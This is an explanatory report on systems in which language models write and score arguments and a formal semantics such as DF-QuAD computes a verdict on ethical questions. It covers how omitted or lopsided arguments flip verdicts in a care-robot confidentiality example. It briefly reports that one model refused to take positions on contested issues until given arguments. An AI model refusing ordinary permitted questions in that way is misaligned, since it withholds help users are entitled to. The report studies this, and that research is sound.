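# Omission and one-sidedness in model-generated arguments for ethical decisions

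## How language models and formal argumentation are combined to decide an ethical question

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that deals with conflicting reasons. A researcher writes down a set of arguments, records which ones count against which others, and applies a fixed rule to determine which to accept. The field is more than thirty years old, but for most of that time people had to prepare the arguments by hand, which limited its practical use. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have largely removed the need for this manual work. Several research groups have built systems in which a model writes reasons for and against an answer, and a formal rule computes the answer from those reasons.

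This approach is appealing for ethical questions because the reader can inspect every argument and redo the arithmetic, whereas a chatbot that just answers "yes, tell her" gives the reader little to check. But the rule operates only on the arguments it receives. If the model leaves out an important consideration, or makes a better case for one side than that side deserves, the answer can be biased even if the arithmetic is correct.

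### Arguments, attacks and values

The simplest formalism comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. A Dung framework consists only of a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. It does not represent their content or persuasiveness. A rule called a semantics then determines which arguments a reasoner can accept together.

A moral problem that recurs in this literature will serve as an example. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. Carla, also diabetic, keeps some in her house, and Hal has no permission to enter. May he break in and take it? Start with three arguments:

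- A: Hal may take the insulin, because his life depends on it.
- B: Hal may not take it, because it is Carla's property.
- C: Hal does not violate Carla's property if he replaces the insulin afterwards.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The most cautious of the standard rules, the grounded semantics, builds the accepted set in rounds. The first round adds every argument that nothing attacks, here only C. Each later round adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already in the set. A enters in the second round because its only attacker is B, which C attacks. A third round adds nothing, so B stays out. The accepted set is {A, C}, so Hal may take the insulin, provided he replaces it. Without C, the rule would have accepted B and rejected A. Argumentation theorists call C's effect on A reinstatement.

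Some frameworks don't give such a clear answer. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else breaks the tie, the grounded semantics accepts neither. A less cautious approach uses preferred extensions, the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attack and counter every attack from outside. The two opposing arguments then yield two preferred extensions, one for each side, so a dilemma results in two defensible positions.

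In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon trace the insulin dispute to earlier work by Coleman and Christie. Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie objected that no one should die because of poverty, so Hal cannot have an obligation to compensate her. If we add Christie's objection as a fourth argument, D, which attacks C, and run the rounds again, D enters first and puts C out. B then has no attacker left, so it comes in and puts A out. Christie meant his argument to help Hal, but adding it to this framework leads to the conclusion that Hal may not take the insulin, even though every step of the calculation is correct.

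A Dung framework treats all attacks alike, which is part of the trouble. In Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, each argument promotes a value, and an audience ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Let A and D promote life, and B and C promote property. For an audience that puts life first, B's attack on A fails, D defeats C, and the accepted set is {A, B, D}. For an audience that puts property first, D's attack on C fails, C defeats B, and the accepted set is {A, C, D}. Hal may take the insulin under either ranking. Bench-Capon calls an argument that is accepted under every ranking objectively acceptable. His main result is that such arguments can exist, so people who disagree about values may still have to accept the same conclusion.

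Ordinary people do not seem to reason this way. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments, the first of which put a version of the insulin case to 64 undergraduates in Argentina. Participants mostly accepted the arguments whose values they already held, whichever arguments they thought attacked which, and they seldom accepted an argument regardless of how the values ranked. Agreement with a formal verdict and agreement with human judgment therefore need separate checks, though these results do not refute value-based frameworks as a standard for good reasoning.

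### From rankings to numbers

Systems that use language models often replace the ranking with numbers. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, contains arguments, attack links, and support links, by which one argument counts in favour of another. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. The semantics then computes a final strength that takes them into account. The framework is usually a tree with the claim or proposed action at the root. Arguments for and against it branch from the root, and further arguments can branch from those.

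A widely used semantics for QBAFs is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It works in two stages. First it combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of all the arguments on one side:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

A side with no arguments gets 0. Two arguments of strength 0.5 give 0.75, and a third brings the total to 0.875, so each extra argument helps, by less each time, and no side can exceed 1. Then it compares the sides. Write v₀ for the base score of the argument under discussion, vₐ for the combined strength of its attackers and vₛ for that of its supporters:

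- If vₐ is larger, the final strength is v₀ − v₀ · (vₐ − vₛ).
- If vₛ is larger, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) · (vₛ − vₐ).
- If they are equal, the final strength is v₀.

An argument's score moves towards 1 if its supporters are stronger than its attackers, and towards 0 if they are weaker. The difference in strength between the two sides determines how much of the remaining distance the score moves. The calculation starts at the leaves of the tree and ends at the root. For example, an argument with a base score of 0.8 and a single attacker of strength 0.5 falls to 0.4, and the calculation one level up uses this new score.

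### Generation, scoring, computation

Later work builds on the model-driven version developed by a group at Imperial College London. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) present a three-step procedure for deciding whether statements such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" are true.

In the first, a language model generates the arguments. It receives the claim with a request for one short supporting argument, then a request for one attacking argument. The prompt instructs it to write an argument only if it thinks a valid and convincing one exists, and otherwise to return "N/A". In the shallow version of the system, the argument set contains the claim and at most two arguments. The deeper version adds a supporter and an attacker for each of those, which makes up to seven arguments, counting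 the claim. At most two of them bear directly on the claim. Freedman and colleagues allow for wider trees in principle, but in the versions they tested, a second independent reason on the same side could not be entered as a separate argument.

Next, a model scores each argument from 0% to 100%, and this number becomes the argument's base score. The scoring prompt asks for a single figure that covers both how well the argument supports or refutes the statement above it and whether the argument is accurate. These are closely related for factual claims, but an ethical argument such as "He asked me not to tell" can be true and still leave open how much it should count. A model that scores ethical arguments is therefore assigning moral weight, using instructions that Freedman and colleagues wrote for judging evidence.

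The root claim needs a base score too, and they tried two options. One sets it to a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments determine the outcome. The other uses the scorer's confidence in the claim itself, which makes the starting point close to the model's lean, the answer it gives when asked directly before it writes any arguments. In the Kepler example, the supporter scores 0.85, the attacker scores 0.70, and the reported result is 0.75. DF-QuAD would give only 0.575 from a neutral start, so the claim must have started at about 0.71.

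The last step uses no language model. The semantics, DF-QuAD in the main experiments, computes the claim's final strength, and the claim counts as true if that strength is above 0.5. Freedman and colleagues say they neither tuned nor validated this threshold. The method was roughly as accurate as ordinary prompting, and they say its main advantage is that people can inspect and correct the reasoning.

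### A care robot and a broken confidence

Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly man who has stopped taking his heart medicine and has asked the robot not to tell anyone. Should the robot tell his daughter, who does not know?

The root of the tree is the proposal "the robot should tell the daughter", with a base score of 0.5. The generator supplies one supporter, that telling her protects her father's life, and one attacker, that he asked for confidentiality. The scorer gives the supporter 0.8 and the attacker 0.6. Each side has a single argument, so the combined strengths are 0.8 and 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. That is above 0.5, so the robot tells her.

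The 0.6 depends on the formula as well as on the case, so it should not be read as a 60% probability that telling her is right. Freedman and colleagues also tried a second semantics, quadratic energy, which subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' to get a difference z. It then moves the base score by the fraction z²/(1 + z²) of the remaining distance to 1, or to 0 if z is negative. On the same arguments it gives about 0.52, which is the same verdict with lower apparent confidence. When the root's base score is 0.5, the verdict under DF-QuAD depends only on which side has the larger combined strength.

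An omission is a relevant consideration that is missing from the argument set. In this example, neither argument mentions that the father may be competent to refuse treatment. That point is a decisive consideration if including it would change the verdict. Many omissions are harmless. The generator might not mention that the daughter lives nearby, for instance, but the robot would tell her either way.

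One-sidedness is a systematic difference in the number, wording or scoring of arguments that favours one side beyond what the merits warrant. Here the generator might describe the danger of heart failure in vivid detail and cover the father's request in one flat sentence, and the scorer might then score the vivid argument higher for it. One lopsided run proves little, since model outputs vary from run to run. Unequal scores are also not a fault in themselves. If a threat to life really does outweigh a promise of silence, 0.8 against 0.6 may be about right, and forcing the two scores to be equal would introduce a bias. One-sidedness is harder to establish than omission, in large part because researchers can seldom look up which side of an ethical question deserved to win, as they can with factual claims.

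### A sound computation and a sound verdict

A sound semantics guarantees that the same set of arguments with the same scores always produces the same result, and that this result follows from the set by a published rule. The visible arguments are therefore the basis of the verdict. There is no such guarantee for a chatbot's written-out reasoning, because the stated steps may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

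Freedman and colleagues also prove two properties of DF-QuAD that matter for disputing a verdict. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the root contains an even number of attacks and "con" if the number is odd, so an attack on an attacker is pro. Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the final strength of the root, and neither does adding a new pro argument. The reverse holds for con arguments. Correcting the argument set therefore never moves the verdict in the wrong direction. In one of their examples, the system wrongly classified a claim as false because of an attacking argument scored at 0.9. A user who spots the bad reasoning in that argument and lowers its score to 0.5 gets the correct answer.

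These properties do not fully carry over to the other formalisms. In the insulin case, Christie's argument was meant to support Hal but had the opposite effect. Formally, it was a con argument because it stood three attacks away from A. Whoever draws the links between arguments decides which side each one supports, and in a model-driven system the model produces the links as well as the arguments.

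The guarantee does not ensure that the generator has produced the right arguments. The robot's verdict follows from a supporting argument scored 0.8 and an attacking argument scored 0.6, and it would follow just as rigorously if the generator had left out the promise of confidentiality. The right to contest is of limited help with such omissions. A user who reads two arguments can judge whether they are true and fairly scored, but has to think of a missing third unaided, and people consult such a system partly because they have not thought of everything.

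The guarantee does not cover the choice of semantics either. Take a proposal with a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.9 and two attackers of strength 0.5 each. DF-QuAD combines the attackers to 0.75, which is less than the support, so the proposal's score rises to 0.575. Quadratic energy adds them to 1.0, which is more than the support, so the score falls to just under 0.5. Two respectable rules thus give opposite verdicts on the same arguments, because they differ in whether several moderate reasons can outweigh one strong reason. That is an ethical question, and the designer answers it by choosing a formula, perhaps without noticing.

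The rule for ties is also a moral choice. Freedman and colleagues count a claim as true only if it scores above 0.5. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), which also uses DF-QuAD, counts a score of exactly 0.5 as true. If the reasons for and against telling the daughter balance perfectly, a robot would keep the secret under the first rule and reveal it under the second. This difference hardly matters in fact-checking. For an action that cannot be undone, there is a good case for a threshold well above 0.5, but no theorem about DF-QuAD determines how far above.

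In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of labour. They want the model to assemble arguments at scale, the formal solver to compute the conclusions, and people to recognise when a formally valid conclusion is practically or ethically unacceptable. That seems right, but people can only do this if they have some independent idea of what a complete and fair set of arguments would contain.

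### Which systems exist

Formal argumentation about ethics long predates its combination with language models. In the earlier systems, people wrote the arguments or the rules that produce them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent Hal and Carla by whether each has insulin, has money and is alive, and generate arguments from a fixed template: in these circumstances, perform this action, which will bring about this goal and promote this value. They pair the template with seventeen critical questions, each a possible attack on an argument, such as whether the action has a side effect that demotes some other value. The thoroughness comes from the template, which can mention only the facts and values its designers choose.

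*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) adds formal argumentation to the Value Driven Agent, an eldercare robot that is the nearest precedent for the care robot. The robot reminds a patient to take medication, warns the patient after a refusal, and notifies an overseer if the warning does not help. Ethicists judged which of two actions was preferable in cases where they agreed, and a learning program extracted a general principle from those judgments. At each moment the robot rates its six possible actions on seven duties, including preventing harm to the patient and respecting autonomy, and performs the action that the principle ranks first. The argumentation layer reconstructs this choice as a set of arguments, so that the robot can justify and explain it. Confidentiality is not one of the seven duties, so a father's request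 for silence could count at most under autonomy or the duty to honour commitments. Human designers therefore omit things too, but their list is fixed and anyone can read it in advance, whereas a language model draws up a new one for every case.

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) continues this tradition with hand-written rules. It attaches weights to the facts of a situation but deliberately not to the ethical principles. The program lists the possible resolutions of a dilemma with the cost of each, and a person chooses among them. Another advisory system bases its arguments on the norms of several stakeholders. None of these systems uses a language model to write the arguments.

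The model-driven systems have the opposite gap. Freedman and colleagues tested only factual claims: common misconceptions, general-knowledge puzzles and medical exam questions. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a successor with a specially trained generator and scorer, but it too classifies claims, as true, false or uncertain. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) is closer in form, because the root of each tree is a decision option rather than a factual claim, but its example is the treatment of a brain tumour. Han and colleagues compared several systems of this kind on fact-checking and on debates. Some of the debates may well concern moral topics, but the systems had to predict which side won over the audience, whether a reply changed someone's mind, or which party won in court, and a poor moral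 argument can achieve any of these results.

Two projects from 2026 come close to combining language models and formal argumentation to decide an ethical question. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. A language model records whether each comment attributes harm, intent, empathy or apology to the poster, and rates how well the comment reasons. A solver then finds the combination of those four findings that conflicts least with the better-reasoned comments, and a fixed decision tree turns that combination into a moral verdict. On 600 heavily disputed posts, this verdict differed 62% of the time from the forum's own, which follows the most upvoted comment. The method answers a moral question by formal computation, but the arguments come from people and the model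 only codes them. The four categories also leave out consent, imbalances of power and the history between the parties, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge, so the solver cannot weigh consent however many commenters raise it.

The other project uses model-written moral arguments but has no formal semantics to compute a verdict from them. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and trained a small language model to argue them from assigned ethical standpoints. The same model compared the resulting arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. A logic solver was used only to confirm beforehand that the two duties in each dilemma really conflict. On ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after. Its accuracy at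 identifying the moral of a fable, where there is an agreed right answer, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This setting differs from one where a verdict is formally computed, but there too a procedure can become more consistent without its moral judgments improving.

*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) argues for using structured dialogues to bring human ethical preferences into decisions that people make jointly with a language model. It describes a research direction rather than a working system.

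As of October 2026, there appears to be no published system for ethical questions in which a language model writes and scores the arguments, a formal semantics computes the verdict, and researchers check how good the verdicts are. Such a system is technically feasible, since developers have already extended the Freedman method into a web application that accepts any yes-or-no decision, which includes the care-robot question. The evaluation is missing, so most of what anyone can currently say about omission and one-sidedness in such a system has to come from separate studies of how the formulas respond to a changed argument set and of what language models leave out or favour when they argue about other things.

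## How missing or lopsided arguments change the computed verdict

The care-robot example is small enough that readers can calculate by hand how a faulty set of arguments changes the verdict. The robot tells the daughter because a supporting argument of strength 0.8 (telling her protects her father's life) outweighs an attacking argument of strength 0.6 (he asked for confidentiality), which puts the proposal at 0.6. The variations below are illustrative and use invented scores.

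### Four changes to the care-robot case

Suppose the father stopped taking his medicine on medical advice, and the generator left this out. This fact counts against telling the daughter, since there may be no danger to warn her about. If it is added as an argument with a strength of 0.7, the combined attack rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.88. This exceeds the support of 0.8, so the result is 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.08 = 0.46, and the robot now keeps the secret. The medical advice was decisive, but nothing in the original output showed that it was missing.

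Wording alone can have the same effect. In the original two-argument example, the confidentiality argument might have scored 0.6 only because the generator gave it one flat sentence. If it had been argued as well as the opposing argument, it would have scored 0.85. Attack would then exceed support by 0.05, the result would be 0.475, and the robot would again stay silent. A reviewer checking for missing points would not detect this problem, because none are missing.

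If the medical advice is restored at 0.7 and the generator adds a reworded duplicate of the supporter, such as "informing the daughter could prevent a fatal heart attack", also at 0.8, support becomes 1 − 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.96. The result is 0.54, and the robot tells her after all. DF-QuAD combines arguments using the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. Two phrasings of one reason are not independent, but the formula uses only their scores, so someone has to merge duplicates before the calculation.

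The last change adds a reply to the original case. The generator answers the confidentiality argument with "a promise of silence does not cover a danger to life", at 0.5. The attacker falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the proposal rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If the generator had also answered the supporter just as strongly, the supporter would have fallen to 0.4 and the proposal would have ended at 0.55. So a model can favour one side by rebutting only the other, even when the opening arguments are balanced. The reply also weakens later corrections. Adding the medical advice now brings the combined attack to only 0.79, and the proposal still passes, at 0.505.

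Quadratic energy, the alternative semantics that adds strengths instead of combining them, gives the same verdict in each case:

| Argument set | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Medical advice added (0.7) | 0.46 | 0.40 | No |
| Confidentiality scored 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.499 | No |
| Medical advice and a duplicate supporter | 0.54 | 0.54 | Yes |
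| Reply to the confidentiality argument (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.55 | Yes |

### How strong a missing argument has to be

With a base score of 0.5, the verdict is yes exactly when the combined support S is greater than the combined attack A. A missing attacker of strength w would raise the attack to

1 − (1 − A)(1 − w) = A + w(1 − A)

and the verdict flips once this exceeds S, that is, when

w > (S − A)/(1 − A).

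In the original case this is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A single missing objection would have kept the robot silent if it were stronger than 0.5, but not if it were weaker. At exactly 0.5 the sides tie, and the tie rule decides. w can also stand for the combined strength of several missing objections. Two objections of strength 0.3 combine to 0.51, so two omissions can change the verdict together even if neither would alone.

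The threshold depends on more than the margin between the sides. With S = 0.8 and no attackers, it is 0.8, so a completely one-sided argument set looks more robust than the balanced one, although that may be because the generator left attackers out. If the scorer gives even one supporter a score of 1, the threshold is 1 and no missing attacker can do more than force a tie. A high threshold is therefore reassuring only if there is an independent reason to trust the scores.

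The effect of a missing argument also depends on which argument it attacks. The medical advice could attack the supporter instead of the proposal, because it casts doubt on whether telling the daughter protects anyone. In the versions that Freedman and colleagues tested, it could only attack the supporter, since each argument has at most one attacker and the confidentiality argument already attacks the proposal. The supporter then drops from 0.8 to 0.24 and the proposal to 0.32, much lower than the 0.46 that results when the advice attacks the proposal directly. The flip threshold here is (S − A)/S, or 0.25. This is half the strength needed to reverse the verdict by attacking the proposal directly, because the missing argument weakens the only argument for the proposal.

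The threshold also depends on the choice of semantics. Under quadratic energy, a missing attacker of the proposal only has to exceed the difference between the two totals, which is 0.2, to change the verdict. Omitting an objection of strength 0.3 would therefore change the verdict under quadratic energy but not under DF-QuAD.

These calculations assume a neutral starting point. Suppose the proposal starts at 0.7 because the scorer was 70% confident that the robot should tell. Even an attacker of strength 1 against the proposal leaves it at 0.7 − 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.56. This means no omitted direct objection to the proposal can change the verdict. Only an attack on its supporter, with a strength of about 0.61 or more, could do so. Starting from the model's lean makes the verdict less sensitive to missing arguments and, for the same reason, harder to correct.

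Designers have a reason to start from the model's own confidence. When Freedman and colleagues ran GPT-4o on medical exam claims with one argument per side, accuracy was 0.74 from a neutral start and 0.83 from the model's own confidence. Asking the model directly gave 0.85. On those claims, the model's confidence was better evidence than the arguments. A model can have learned the answers to medical exam questions, however, so these results don't justify assuming that its confidence is equally informative on ethical questions.

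### The direction of the error

In a tree-shaped QBAF under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument (one whose path to the root contains an even number of attacks) never lowers the root's final strength, and adding a con argument never raises it. Freedman and colleagues call this property "argument relation contestability".

The proof treats an absent argument as present with a base score of 0, so adding the argument amounts to raising that score. The increase passes along the single path to the root. Support links preserve the direction of a change and attack links reverse it, so an even number of attack links leaves the direction unchanged. Some links may reduce the change to zero, so the property does not guarantee that a pro argument will raise the root's strength.

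The same reasoning covers omissions. In a tree-shaped QBAF, omitting a con argument never lowers the root's score, and omitting a pro argument never raises it. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the generator missed an objection to telling the daughter. If the verdict was already to keep silent, it stands, and nobody needs to score the objection or recompute anything. If the verdict was to tell her, it is now in doubt. The result extends to any number of omissions as long as they are all on one side. If both pro and con arguments are missing, their combined effect on the score could go in either direction.

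Adding an attacker can easily leave the proposal's strength unchanged, because once the scorer has given one attacker a score of 1, the combined attack is already at its maximum. Freedman and colleagues show that quadratic energy satisfies a strict version of the property, in which every added argument changes the root's strength unless that strength is already at an extreme.

This applies only if the other scores stay the same. They do when a user adds an argument by hand, because each scoring prompt contains only one argument and the statement above it. The condition fails when the user asks the model to generate the whole tree again, since any part of the tree may change.

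The other condition is the tree shape, which gives each argument exactly one path to the root and so exactly one side. Ethical considerations often bear on both sides. Suppose the father wants secrecy because he fears his daughter will move him to a care home. That strengthens his reason for asking, but it also suggests that his refusal comes from fear and not from a considered view of his treatment. The system can enter this fact once and omit one of its effects, or enter it as two arguments with separate scores. If it enters both, the theorem no longer determines which way the verdict will move.

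### Dung frameworks and value-based frameworks

Dung frameworks have no strengths, so an omission there either changes nothing or changes an argument's status completely. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation*, survey what happens when someone adds arguments to such a framework. One of their examples has five arguments, and the care-robot story fits it if we give the father some more history:

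- a: The robot should tell the daughter.
- b: He asked for confidentiality.
- c: Telling her would destroy his trust in the robot.
- d: He has dementia and no longer remembers asking.
- e: Last week's memory test was normal.

Both b and c attack a, d attacks both b and c, and e attacks d. Nothing attacks e, so e is in, d is out, b and c are in, and a is out. The robot therefore keeps silent. Adding one argument against e, that the test results belong to another patient, reverses the status of all five arguments, even though the addition is four steps away from the proposal. With e out, d is in, so b and c are out and a is in.

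Numerical semantics reinstate arguments too, but by degrees. Take the same chain without c, with a starting at 0.5 and every other argument at 0.8. Under DF-QuAD, the news about the test results raises a from 0.16 to 0.37. (It could not rise above 0.5 in any case, because nothing supports it directly.)

Baumann and colleagues also extend a theorem of Baumann and Brewka. For any set of arguments with no internal attack, there is a new argument whose addition makes the standard semantics accept the set. The new argument attacks everything outside the set, and nothing attacks it. So for any position that a Dung framework rejects, there is a formally possible missing argument that would get it accepted. The theorem is only about graphs, so a true and relevant argument with those attacks may not exist. In a DF-QuAD tree, by contrast, a supporter scored 1, or a high enough base score, can protect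 the proposal from any new attacker.

The survey calls the general behaviour "very much non-monotone", meaning that adding arguments can make the semantics accept some arguments and drop others, with no overall direction. In a tree of attacks, counting the attacks on the path still gives the direction. But Dung frameworks may also contain cycles and arguments that reach the conclusion by several routes, in which case counting gives no single answer. However, if the new arguments attack none of the old ones, the old arguments keep their status under most of the common semantics. Baumann and colleagues regard this case as more of an academic exercise for real debates, but it does describe harmless omissions, such as leaving out that the daughter lives nearby. Baumann and Ulbricht (2021) study systematically how adding or removing attackers and supporters affects acceptance.

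A rough counterpart to the flip threshold in this literature is the number of attack links one has to add or remove to get a set of arguments accepted. In the example above, defeating b and c separately takes two new attacks, while discrediting the memory test takes one. A verdict one link away from reversal looks fragile, although the count doesn't reflect whether anyone could plausibly make that attack.

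In a value-based framework, users supply their own ranking of values, but this protects them from a generator with different priorities only for values that appear in the argument set. Suppose the generator produces two arguments that attack each other, one for telling the daughter, which promotes life, and one for keeping silent, which promotes trust. Consider an audience that ranks autonomy first, life second and trust third. Neither argument promotes autonomy, so no ranking can give it any weight. Life outranks trust, and the robot tells her. If someone then adds the argument that the father is competent and has refused treatment, which promotes autonomy and attacks telling, the attack succeeds for this audience and the robot stays silent.

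Baumann and colleagues similarly observe that, in frameworks with preferences, changing the preferences amounts to changing which attacks count among the existing arguments. Re-ranking therefore cannot repair an omission, and it can even make one harder to spot. If every argument promotes life, all audiences will accept the same conclusions however they rank values, and those conclusions will qualify as objectively acceptable in Bench-Capon's sense. That agreement would come from the absence of other values rather than from common ground among the audiences.

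### Arguments known to be uncertain

Argumentation theorists have a formalism for incomplete information that might apply to omission. *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, by Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues, divides the arguments and attacks of a Dung framework into a definite part and an uncertain part. A completion is an ordinary framework that keeps every definite element and includes or excludes each uncertain one. An argument is *possibly* accepted if the semantics accepts it in at least one completion, and *necessarily* accepted if the semantics accepts it in all of them.

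In the insulin case, Hal wants to break into Carla's house. In this example, arguments A (his life depends on the insulin) and B (the insulin is Carla's property) are definite, while C (he will replace the insulin) and D (Christie's objection that he cannot owe compensation) are uncertain. That gives four completions, and the grounded semantics accepts A only in the one that contains C but not D. Taking the insulin is therefore possibly, but not necessarily, permissible. This result is more informative than a yes or no because it shows that the answer depends on whether C and D belong in the argument set.

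Some semantics, such as the preferred one, can yield several extensions, so Baumeister and colleagues also distinguish between accepting an argument in some extension and accepting it in every extension. They call an argument a hopeless case if it is in no extension of any completion. The checks can take a lot of computation. With n uncertain arguments, there can be 2ⁿ completions. Under the grounded semantics, the ordinary acceptance question is easy, but the possible and necessary versions belong to classes of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Baumeister and colleagues nevertheless report that their solver works well in practice.

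The formalism suits several situations that a model-driven system might meet. One is merging the frameworks of several agents, where whatever appears in all of them becomes definite and the rest becomes uncertain. Baumeister, Neugebauer and colleagues mention two others in *Verification in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, namely that arguments are still being gathered and that some information cannot be obtained by anyone. In *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), uncertain arguments may turn out not to belong to the system, for example because an agent does not know enough about its environment. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) adds dependencies between uncertain arguments, so that a modeller can rule out some of the completions. For example, "He stopped on medical advice" and "no doctor knows that he stopped"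 could both be uncertain, with no completion containing both.

All of these require someone to list the uncertain arguments first. If the robot's designers wonder whether the father had medical advice, they can enter that argument as uncertain and check how much the verdict depends on it. If the designers don't think of the argument and the generator doesn't produce it, no completion will include it, and a verdict that is "necessary" relative to the list can still be wrong because of the omission.

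Representing a missing objection as a blank would stop the label "necessary" from distinguishing strong verdicts from weak ones. A blank is an uncertain argument without content, which attacks the conclusion and which nothing attacks. The conclusion therefore always falls in some completion, so no conclusion is ever necessary. The flip threshold handles the blank better. It leaves the content of the missing argument open and gives the strength that argument would need to change the verdict, so a person can at least ask whether an unnoticed objection that strong is plausible.

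### Whether a language model would judge better

Unlike a formal semantics, which is limited to the argument set, a language model can in principle draw on outside information. If it read the two care-robot arguments and gave the verdict itself, its reasoning might include the fact that patients sometimes stop a medicine on their doctor's instructions. Two related studies measured how much a model's answer changes with the arguments it receives, but neither tested whether the model supplies the missing consideration.

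In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote a question on each of 30 contested historical, political and religious topics, with three to seven short arguments for only one side, 132 arguments in all. Five models answered each question 50 times, with and without the arguments, and the majority answer counted as the model's response. The prompt presented the arguments either as a block of text or as a dialogue in which the model appeared to have already agreed with each of them.

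When plain yes-or-no questions came with the arguments in a block, gpt-oss-120b sided with the arguments on 18 of the 30 topics, up from 4. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 3 to 13, and Mistral 7B from 0 to 3. To check that the content mattered, Cisneros-Velarde swapped in arguments from other questions, and the count for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 13 to 2. The check was less conclusive for the two smallest models, because in a few settings swapping arguments within the same class of topic made no difference.

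Most opinions stayed negative or neutral despite the one-sided arguments. This is mildly encouraging for a judge given a lopsided argument set, but it could equally reflect an existing leaning that the arguments failed to shift. Such a leaning would not protect the judge if it had also produced the lopsided set. The answer format also had a large effect. In the dialogue version, gpt-oss-120b sided with the arguments on 5 topics when asked to answer "yes" or "no" and on 17 when asked to answer "I agree" or "I disagree". DF-QuAD has its own arbitrary features, but it would give the same result for both formats.

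Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) ran a larger test, with arguments on both sides. Their MillStone benchmark uses 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, with 517 arguments for and 498 against, all written by people. Each model answered neutrally worded questions under eleven conditions: no arguments, arguments on one side only, a three-to-one majority for either side, or equal numbers. With six phrasings and fifteen repetitions, the full test came to 105,930 prompts per model. Five models from 2024 and 2025 took the full test, and four others were tested only on the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

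The answers generally followed the balance of the arguments. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether to take down historic statues and given no arguments, its answers split evenly. It was in favour every time when given only arguments in favour, and against 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. On this issue, a generator that omitted one side would have almost completely determined the judge's verdict.

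Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance reform of 2010, Llama 3.1 405B took the negative view 100% of the time. Adding one favourable argument reduced that to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single contrary argument moved the answers by more than 50% on at least one issue. Under DF-QuAD, three arguments of strength 0.6 combine to 0.936, and one opposing argument would have to be stronger than that to overturn them. On some issues, then, a model judge is far more sensitive to one missing argument than the formula is. The lone argument may have been the strongest, or it may only have returned the model to the view it already leaned towards, and the figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

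The judge also has no equivalent of argument relation contestability. One-sided arguments against banning TikTok moved Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% towards the ban, and three other models showed shifts against the arguments they were given, most of them small. Claude Opus 4 had 26 such shifts, which Triedman and Shmatikov attribute to its tendency to refuse to take a position until it has some arguments. On gun control, for instance, it refused 83.3% of the time, and adding arguments ended the refusals even when the two sides were balanced.

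On other issues, arguments made little difference. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time before it had read any arguments. The five models on the full test scored between 5.2 and 7.1 out of 100 on the summary measure of open-mindedness. This measure counts only complete reversals of the majority answer and gives most weight to balanced arguments, which provide little reason for a reversal, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model is closed-minded. Triedman and Shmatikov describe all the models as open-minded and do not treat any particular score as correct.

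Replacing the judge with a different model would only partly help, because arguments that swayed one model tended to sway the others. The median correlation was 0.72 within a model family and 0.51 between families.

A model judge might detect an omission that a formula never could, and newer models may do so more often. But a model's sensitivity to missing arguments varies with the issue and the wording of the question. With DF-QuAD, a reviewer can calculate from two numbers how strong a missing objection would have to be to change the verdict. With a model judge, the reviewer has to write the objection and run the model again, which is possible only if they have already found the omission.

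## How language models come to leave considerations out

The designer's choice of how many arguments to request and how to word the question excludes some considerations before the model writes anything. The model omits others when it refuses to argue a side, misses a fact, or leaves out a point that it would have listed if asked differently. A designer can fix a bad request much more easily than recover a fact that the model missed.

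### How many arguments the system requests

The system that Freedman and colleagues tested allows only one direct argument for the proposal and one against it, each at most 128 tokens long, or roughly a hundred words.

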